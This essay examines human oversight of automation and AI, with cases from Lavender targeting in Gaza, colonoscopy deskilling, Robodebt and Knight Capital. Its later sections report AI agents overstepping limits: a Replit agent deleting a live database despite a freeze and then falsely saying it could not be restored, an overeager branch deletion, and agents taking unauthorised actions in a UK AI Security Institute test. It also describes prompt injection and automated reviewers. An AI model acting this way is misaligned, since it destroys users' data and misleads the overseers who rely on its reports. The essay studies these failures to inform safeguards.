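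Errors were not rare in this case, unlike in the invoice example. The officers said they knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, it had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and checking that a target was male would not have saved any of the men among them. The officers more likely accepted this because of the demand for speed, since boredom with a nearly perfect machine cannot explain it. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, while spending 20 minutes on each would take more than 12,000. Abraham also quotes a book by the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200, which described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

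The IDF rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. It did not address the claim about 20 seconds.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to, since a directive can require an independent check that officers do not carry out. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also found them partly compatible and identified the central question as what happens after the machine's initial analysis. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the army's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy,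 but that outsiders could not fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems.

More testimony appeared in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's term for collateral damage. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, it consists almost entirely of interviews with anonymous officers and soldiers from elite intelligence units. They say that the army set a number of civilian deaths it would accept for each potential strike. If so, assessing harm to civilians may also have become partly a matter of comparing an estimate with a limit.

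The army denies that as well. In a seven-point rebuttal reproduced in Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026), it says that its directives never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, that AI has never independently selected targets, and that Lavender is a database to assist analysts, not a list of approved targets. i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reports a military official's claim that targeting has seven stages and that everyone interviewed in the film served in the first.

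That objection is reasonable for claims about how commanders planned and approved strikes. It is weaker for claims about how officers identified people as targets, because the army says in its rebuttal that only authorised intelligence officers do this. Later stages would correct a hasty identification only if someone rechecked whether the person was a militant. The army does not say in the rebuttal how long identification took.

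Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists, that analysts used it, and that people were formally responsible for identifying targets. They still dispute how carefully those people checked the targets. A legal analysis discussed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, concluded that the system violates international humanitarian law, but this does not establish how long officers spent on each name.

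Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical essay in +972 Magazine, argues that a human signature shows very little when a system produces targets by the thousand and officers approve them in seconds. This point has force whether or not one accepts the essay's wider accusations. To show that its checks are real, the Israeli army could plant known errors, as Anthropic did. It could add the files of people it knew to be civilians to the lists before approval, with a safeguard to prevent any strike on them, and count how many its officers rejected.

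## How people lose the ability to take decisions back

Planting errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention, but not whether they could do the job themselves if they had to switch the machine off. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can take that ability away. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators to handle the hard cases without the routine work that would prepare them.

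To take a decision back from an AI system, an organisation needs more than a way to switch the system off. It needs enough people who can still make the decision well and who know enough about the current situation to start. It also needs the records and procedures those people work from. The organisation can lose any of these without noticing while the system keeps working.

### Losing the skill

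Deskilling is losing a skill by no longer practising it. Bainbridge's example is an operator who has to move a process to a new level. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the process moves smoothly, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may have become a beginner again. Operators also tend to take over when a fault calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal. If the process then starts to swing, they may not know whether the fault or their own clumsiness is the cause.

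Mental skills fade too. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they come to understand a process by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for this practice. Many of the people who supervised automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and she noted a concern that later operators would never acquire the skills the plants were relying on.

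### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that AI can deskill professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies done before the AI was introduced.

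In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. Doctors may also have looked less carefully because they were busier, but the researchers had no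 data on how long each examination took. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which would also happen if those centres had had an unusually good few months beforehand.

Doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when they used the AI, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had it, although chance could account for the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in those trials had already become worse at working without it. But the numbers would look the same if the second group of patients was healthier.

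Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors probably had not forgotten how to find adenomas. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to AI help may become less motivated and less focused without it. That might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 per cent of patients before they used AI and 30.0 per cent after they stopped. The Polish doctors, by contrast, were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling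 may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether.

The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The trial could also have missed a decline, since the figures for those doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Hospitals have good reason to keep measuring how well their doctors work without AI, but nobody has yet shown that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skill.

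### Never learning the skill

AI can also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. This is easier to test, because researchers can randomly decide who gets help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a software library they had never used. Half of them could ask an AI assistant, which was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. (In two early pilots, between a quarter and about a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.)

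Programmers with AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz and were not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught the programmers without AI how the library worked. The result is worrying for human oversight because people who check AI-written code need to be able to find errors in it. Anthropic makes the same point in its summary of the study.

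Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then asked it about the code averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The study covered about an hour of work and tested how well people learned something new, not whether they lost something they already knew.

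*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a larger set of experiments with simpler tasks. In one, participants worked through fraction problems with or without GPT-5 before the researchers removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group got 71 per cent right, against 77 per cent for the others. Within the AI group, those who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints got 76 per cent. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so some of the gap may reflect annoyance or lack of effort, and people at work would usually have more reason to try.

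An employer cannot detect the problem by looking at finished work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that someone who uses AI to practise and someone who uses it to avoid practising can produce the same output. Testing people without AI can help distinguish the two. Short experiments also do not show what is happening across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover many people but do not show what they have learned.

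### Losing track of the situation

A person can keep every skill and still be unable to take over, because they do not know what the system is doing. Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up a mental picture of what the process was doing and what it was likely to do next. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer does not have this picture, and must either act on very little information or take time to work out what has happened.

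Operators cannot solve this problem by watching the computer all day. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators write down the readings regularly, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

AI agents create the same difficulty in office work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a user study in which coding agents let people finish programming tasks without understanding the code. Even an excellent programmer may not understand a program that an agent wrote overnight. Similarly, if an agent has agreed new payment dates with 40 suppliers, a clerk who takes over still knows how to check an invoice but doesn't know which suppliers have agreed to wait.

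This clerk needs an up-to-date list of the agreements and enough time to read it, and more practice would not help. A company could therefore have the agent record each commitment in a form people can use, and limit how many it makes before someone reviews them.

### Losing staff, records and procedures

An organisation can lose the ability to do a job even if some of its employees can still do it. Suppose 20 clerks each process 30 invoices a day by hand. The company buys software and keeps two clerks, who practise regularly to stay as good as they were. If the software fails, they can process 60 of the 600 invoices that arrive each day, and 2,700 will pile up in a five-day week. The company could hire more clerks, but the two who know the work would have to train them while dealing with the backlog.

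Staff turnover makes this worse. If 15 per cent of employees leave each year, about a fifth of those who once did the work by hand will still be there after ten years. Their replacements may be good at supervising the software without ever having done the job.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes how this could happen in software development. It predicts that if organisations stop hiring junior developers now, they will have no senior developers in five to ten years, although they will need people who can check what the AI writes. The forecast assumes that people can become senior developers only by working as junior ones. A single company could hire experienced people from its competitors, but this would not fix a shortage across the whole industry.

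Records and procedures also go out of date when nobody uses them. A manual for paying invoices by hand may describe forms and bank contacts that no longer exist, and the company won't find out until it needs the manual. Even a current manual leaves things out. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence for whatever the instructions do not cover.

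AI can also improve an organisation's records. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, found that they were writing down knowledge they had previously kept in their heads, because AI agents needed it as guidance. These notes could also help new employees. But they would be of little use in an emergency if the system storing them had failed along with the agent.

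### Whether oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who review AI agents' work all day become worse at judging it. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can study them. Overseers develop approval fatigue and start to take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. They then get less practice in judging the work, which makes the next review harder.

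Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the whole sequence is thin. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people whose job is to oversee the AI, and some of it is users' own accounts on blogs and forums.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and may treat an approval as a sign of good work. Suppose clerks approve 90 per cent of payments when the invoice software notes that the bank details may be wrong, because some stop to check, but 99 per cent of the same payments when it leaves the warning out. A vendor that rewards approvals will train the software to omit such warnings, even if nobody there wants clerks to be careless. The clerks will then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals will become less informative.

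Mitchell and colleagues have not measured such a loop in a real product. The loop depends on developers training on approvals without checking them, so a developer could weaken it by having experts review a sample of approved actions and training on the experts' judgments.

### Friction, rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Some add deliberate friction, such as making reviewers record their own opinion before they see the agent's, or asking them what evidence would change their minds. Another is to rotate people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that someone still understands it well enough to oversee it.

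Their paper draws these ideas from earlier research and does not test them on people who oversee agents. Friction has some experimental support from other settings. A 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike such systems. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which practising maths with GPT-4 harmed high school students' later work without it, though a version designed to tutor them partly reduced the harm.

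The Polish colonoscopy study happened to be a weak test of rotation. Its doctors worked with or without AI depending on the date, and their detection rate without AI still fell. If AI caused the decline, this kind of alternation was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian doctors performed as well as before during a long period without AI, but the trial had no comparison group that kept using it, so it cannot show that working without AI preserved their skill.

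Where AI makes fewer mistakes than people, practicing without it also exposes real patients or customers to extra errors. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that was too risky. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

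### When nobody misses a lost skill

People can lose many skills without harm. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed professionals from raw calculation to concentrate on bookkeeping and tax strategies. They expect that remembering the exact syntax of code will also matter less. In Choudhuri's survey, nearly 37 per cent of the developers described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. These self-reports are not a test of ability, but they suggest that some people learn new skills as they lose old ones.

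Whether a company should pay to preserve a skill depends on how much harm the skill would prevent. Suppose its invoice software fails for a week once every ten years, and each failure would cost $50,000 in late fees if nobody could pay invoices by hand. The fees would average $5,000 a year, so spending $20,000 a year to keep clerks in practice would be a waste. If a similar failure at a hospital would do $5 million worth of harm, the average would be $500,000 a year, and spending $20,000 a year on practice would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 4% of that harm.

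Losing the skill is therefore acceptable when the machine is reliable enough, when its failures do little harm, or when another fallback exists. A second program that could take over the payments within a day would help the company more than two well-practised clerks. Bainbridge thought that a process should shut down automatically where stopping it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down this way, because someone or something has to keep flying it. Human skill does not help when a process can fail within seconds, so she argued that such a process needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

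Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators hardly ever get to practise. That investment makes sense if a rare failure would be disastrous and a person could still prevent the worst of it.

People also need skill to notice that a machine has gone wrong, and a backup is no use if nobody realises it is needed. A company that no longer employs anyone who understands its invoices can still tell when its payment program stops working, but it will find it harder to notice that the program is paying the wrong amounts. Another AI system could check the payments, but it might make the same mistakes if it came from the same vendor and had learned from the same data.

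## How machines that do not rebel still cause harm

A payment program can pay the wrong amounts without having a goal of its own, for example because someone gave it the wrong rule or a technician installed it badly. Two of the best-documented failures of this sort each cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and both involved software far simpler than today's AI.

In March 2026 Anthropic listed four reasons why an AI agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and take more initiative than the user would approve of. It may misjudge what an action will affect. An outsider may redirect it by hiding instructions in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which would be a rebellion.

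This list covers only departures from what the user wanted, so it leaves out harm that the user asks for. A perfectly obedient agent will help a user who asks for the wrong thing in good faith, and will also help one who wants to hurt or cheat somebody else.

### A wrong rule carried out faithfully

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. Robodebt was simple automation, not AI, that compared two sets of records and did a division. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and question witnesses, investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

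Under Australian law, benefits depend on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services knew what people had declared for each fortnight, and the tax office gave it their employers' figures. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given. Employers were allowed to give the whole financial year as the period.

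Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job and receives benefits for the 13 fortnights from January to June, when she earns nothing and correctly declares nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the Australian financial year, which runs from July to June. The system averages this over all 26 fortnights and calculates that she had A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefits.

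In round numbers, not the real Australian rates, her benefit might be A$500 a fortnight, falling by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only A$50, so the system counts A$450 of each payment as a debt, although she owes nothing. Over 13 fortnights that makes A$5,850, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises it to A$6,435.

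The software did the arithmetic correctly here. If the employer had reported the exact dates, the same method would have given the right answer. But people mostly claim benefits when they earn little, so averaging tended to move income into the fortnights when they earned the least.

Before Robodebt, officials sometimes averaged incomes, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady. Robodebt made averaging the default. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Human Services had itself found in 2014 that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff worked out by hand. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but after that finding nobody should have relied on averaging alone.

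The government also removed most of the people who might have caught the errors. Under the old process, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply more detail. For Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, which would have taken staff about 43 years at the old rate.

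The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Recipients now had to prove the system wrong, sometimes for periods five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. Some recipients had moved and never saw a letter. Others logged on and truthfully confirmed the annual figure, and the system averaged it and raised a debt against them.

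In a 2015 pilot, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, so it could expect around 60 per cent of its reviews to end in debts based on averaging, most of them probably wrong. The pilot was a good forecast, since staff and software used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debt calculations in the scheme's last three financial years.

The government eventually repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion from a package of measures, mostly through Robodebt, but AIhub (2023) reports that the scheme's failings ended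 up costing about A$565 million.

Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines that carry out a purpose only resembling the one their owners want. A more capable machine would not necessarily have helped. A language model might have found a payslip in the file that contradicted the average, or asked the woman in the example when she lost her job. But the department instructed the system to treat the employers' figures as the main evidence, and an AI system that followed those instructions faithfully would have raised the same debts.

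### A mistake that outran its owners

Even when the instruction is right, a machine or the people who maintain it can make a mistake. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent found the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. A human assistant could easily make the same mistake. Cancelling one wrong job would do little harm, but some systems repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone understands it.

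Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program that broke customers' orders into smaller orders and sent them to the stock exchanges. In late July it was supposed to install a new version on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new version reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When suitable orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

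Power Peg had once contained a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never tested Power Peg again. Without the counter, the server kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

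Requiring a person to approve each customer's order would not have prevented this, because the 212 orders were ordinary and the fault was in the program that processed them. Knight had several automatic controls on orders before they reached the program, but it had none that compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it.

Knight's staff had warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, ahead of the 9:30 market open, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large, unexplained build-up of shares in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. But the monitoring screen did not display that limit and fell behind when trading was heavy, and reaching the limit did not stop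 the orders.

Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly but took most of an hour to stop it. They tried to find the cause while the program went on trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new version from the seven servers where it worked. This left those servers with the old function too, and the servers began to make the same mistake as the eighth. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance about when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

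The damage from a fault like this is roughly the loss per minute times the number of minutes until somebody stops it. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved around $400 million, even if nobody yet knew what was wrong. But a firm that disconnects whenever something looks odd will also interrupt a lot of good trading. Knight's staff had to make that choice under great pressure and without an agreed rule.

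Robodebt did about as much damage as Knight's failure, but much more slowly. The A$746 million that the government later repaid works out at about A$500,000 a day over four years. Knight's failure was hard to stop because it happened so fast, whereas there was plenty of time to understand the fault in Robodebt. Critics had explained it publicly by early 2017, but the people with the power to stop the scheme chose to let it continue for almost three more years.

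Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test in live trading. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### More initiative than anyone authorised

People use AI agents partly because agents take initiative. A clerk who tells an agent to clear a backlog of invoices does not want to be asked about each one. But the company may be disputing some of them, and an agent that pays those too has followed the instruction in a way the clerk never intended.

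In an example Anthropic gives from its own engineers, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the separate versions of a program that people work on in parallel. The agent searched for branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on one computer. The agent did not ask for clarification, although the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

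Harm of this kind is hard to spot because every step looks like an attempt to help. In Anthropic's tests, its automated reviewer let through 17 per cent of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, but only 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The first sample is small and the second is not from real use, so the tests themselves may explain part of the gap. Still, Anthropic's explanation is plausible. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) has not agreed to let the AI overwrite a colleague's work.

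In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite a clear instruction to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the agent and had declared a freeze on changes. His database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). On 18 July Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by The Stack that Replit "deletes our entire database".

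Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. He said it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The two men had opposite interests, so their agreement makes the basic facts fairly secure.

The reason for the deletion is less clear. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it called its action "a catastrophic error in judgment", but a language model can write a convincing apology without a reliable record of what caused its behaviour. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. The technology blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. Replit's instructions for users described how to restore an earlier version.

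If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up data that he could have recovered within minutes. Someone who relies on an agent to do the work may also rely on it to explain what went wrong, but an agent that has just misjudged one action is an unreliable source of advice about the next. The freeze had a more basic weakness, because it was an instruction in words to a system that could still delete the database, and it worked only if the agent followed it.

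### Capture by an outsider

An agent can cause harm even when its owner has given it good instructions and the model is trying to follow them. For example, after a prompt injection, the agent still has all the access its owner gave it but uses that access on a stranger's behalf.

The harm an outsider can do by taking control of an AI system depends heavily on what its owner has delegated to it. If invoice software only gives advice, the clerk receives a bad recommendation and may still reject it. If the software can make payments by itself, the outsider may get the money. If it can also write to suppliers and change their bank details, the outsider can do even more. Giving the software more authority to make it useful to its owner therefore also makes it more useful to a thief.

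Criminals deceive human clerks too, with forged invoices and fake calls from the boss. But a trick that fools one clerk may fail on another who knows the supplier's voice or heard about a similar fraud last week. A deception that works on one copy of a program will often work on the others, and an agent that processes 600 invoices a day gives an outsider 600 chances to reach it.

An obedient agent can still cause harm if it follows instructions from the wrong person. Making a model more willing to follow instructions may increase this danger unless it also gets better at telling whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic checks the material its agents read for signs of such instructions and separately checks what the agents do. External limits on an agent's access can reduce the damage if both checks fail.

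### Misuse by the people in charge

A machine's rightful owner may also order it to do something harmful. Prosecutors allege that the officials who ran AKSHI, the agency behind Albania's AI minister, rigged public contracts. Protections against outsiders would not stop people in that position from misusing software they controlled.

Robodebt began with a wrong rule, but it lasted as long as it did partly because officials hid the problem. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 proposal to the Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the government would assess income as before. The Commission concluded that one senior official had deliberately acted to mislead the Cabinet, but could not conclude the same about two others who had worked on the text.

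In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme. The Commission found that both departments acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office, and that Social Services concealed critical information from it. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid the firm's bill but never asked it to finish the opinion, and more than a year later the government was still raising unlawful debts. When the Ombudsman examined the scheme again in 2019, the head of Human Services pressed him to remove a section on legality from his report, and he did.

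Governments hid unlawful policies long before they had computers, but automation reduced the number of people whose cooperation this policy needed. If compliance officers had raised each debt by hand, they would have read files that contradicted the averages, and some would have refused or at least objected. Several objected even under the automated system, including a long-serving employee who told a journalist in January 2017 that it was producing false debts. The employee also said that staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence that recipients or their employers had already provided.

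Removing people from a decision removes their errors, but it also removes potential witnesses. A program that calculates false debts will not report them to a newspaper, as an employee might. Modern AI models could in principle refuse an unlawful order, but the models Köbis and colleagues tested in experiments on cheating usually did what dishonest people asked. A model that refuses orders also has to judge the people it works for, and it may judge them wrongly. Its refusal could stop a harmful scheme, but it could also block an engineer who needs it to do something unusual in an emergency. Developers cannot make a machine fully obedient to its owners and also fully safe from their misuse.

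### Why copies matter

An error in one rule, or in one program that many offices use, can cause many wrong decisions at once, even when it is less likely than a mistake by any one person. Independent errors by many people rarely accumulate in this way. Suppose officials decide 1,000 cases, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of error. They will make about 20 errors on average. In roughly 19 out of 20 such batches, the number will be between 11 and 29, and the chance of more than 50 errors is less than one in ten million.

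Now suppose a single rule decides all 1,000 cases, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the rule is wrong for everyone. The average number of errors is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, half as many as before. But the rule makes no errors in 99 batches out of 100 and gets all 1,000 cases wrong in the other.

The rule is the better choice for anyone who cares only about the average. The choice is harder if errors do more harm when they happen together than when they are spread out. Suppose each error costs a company $10,000 and the company has $5 million in reserve. The officials' errors would cost about $200,000 for every 1,000 cases, which the company could afford. The rule would cost only $100,000 on average, but if it failed it would cost $10 million and bankrupt the company. A company that handled 1,000 cases a year and brought in a new rule each year would have about an 18 per cent chance of going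 bankrupt within 20 years.

This comparison somewhat overstates how independent officials are. They attend the same training and follow the same manual, so they can also all make the same mistake. It may also slightly overstate how uniform AI systems are, because copies of a language model can give different answers when the wording of a case differs. Most real arrangements fall between independent officials and a single rule.

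A shared error also has an advantage, because anyone who finds it in one case can look for it in all the others. The officials' 20 errors would have 20 separate causes, and an auditor might never find most of them. When the Australian government stopped using averaging, it could identify the affected debts by the method used to calculate them. The government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

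Correcting individual decisions does not fix the faulty rule that produced them. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled against the Department of Human Services over one Robodebt debt. The department did not appeal, but the officials responsible treated the fault as a mistake in one file and never worked out what the ruling meant for everyone else whose debt came from the same calculation. A successful appeal against a human official usually corrects that official's error, but one against a program may correct only one of several hundred thousand copies of the same error.

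At Knight, the attempted repair spread the fault. Seven of the eight servers were working, and the difference between them and the eighth was the best clue to what had gone wrong. The technicians made the seven match the eighth, which removed that clue and broke the servers that could have kept running.

### When a machine does not obey

All of these causes assume a machine that at least tries to do what somebody told it to do. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. Four months later, AI agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The test conditions were unusually permissive, and the institute found no resulting harm. The agents were apparently still trying to complete their task.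 However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats the main model involved often went ahead even where it said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Its owners therefore could not assume that it would stay within its limits.

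## Which security measures remain necessary

A company can cap the size of its invoice agent's transfers without knowing why the agent might send money to the wrong place. The agent might misread an invoice, take too much initiative, follow a stranger's hidden instructions or pursue a goal of its own. A bank that refuses every transfer above $20,000 will stop a misdirected transfer of $90,000 in all four cases. Anthropic made this point in March 2026 about the automated reviewer for its coding agent. It had tuned the reviewer to catch honest mistakes and excessive initiative, but said that blocking a dangerous action works regardless of the cause.

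Such limits are needed whether or not machines have hostile aims. Suppose the chance of a serious wrong payment in a given year is 4 per cent from a mistake, 3 per cent from excessive initiative, 2 per cent from an outsider's instructions and 1 per cent from a rebellion, and that no two happen in the same year. A wrong payment would cost $2 million without a limit and $200,000 with one, so the limit would save an average of $180,000 a year (10 per cent of $1.8 million). Someone who thinks rebellion is impossible would put the saving at $162,000. If the limit costs $50,000 a year, it is worth having on either estimate.

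This calculation assumes that the limit works equally well against every cause, which is doubtful. Mistakes happen more or less at random, whereas a capable adversary looks for gaps. A limit that covers 95 per cent of the ways money can leave the company might stop about 95 per cent of mistakes, but none of the attacks by someone who finds the other 5 per cent. If the limit failed completely against outsiders and rebellious machines, it would save only $126,000 a year. It would still be worth having, but the company could lose the full $2 million to an adversary.

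Official guidance mostly follows the same reasoning. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the American standards institute wrote with two US security agencies, gives voluntary advice to organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. This excludes prompt injection, where an adversary supplies the instructions, but the recommended controls, such as minimal access and a fast way to shut an agent down, would limit the damage from that too. The guidance also tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their security frequently, so it does not assume that limits designed for accidents will hold.

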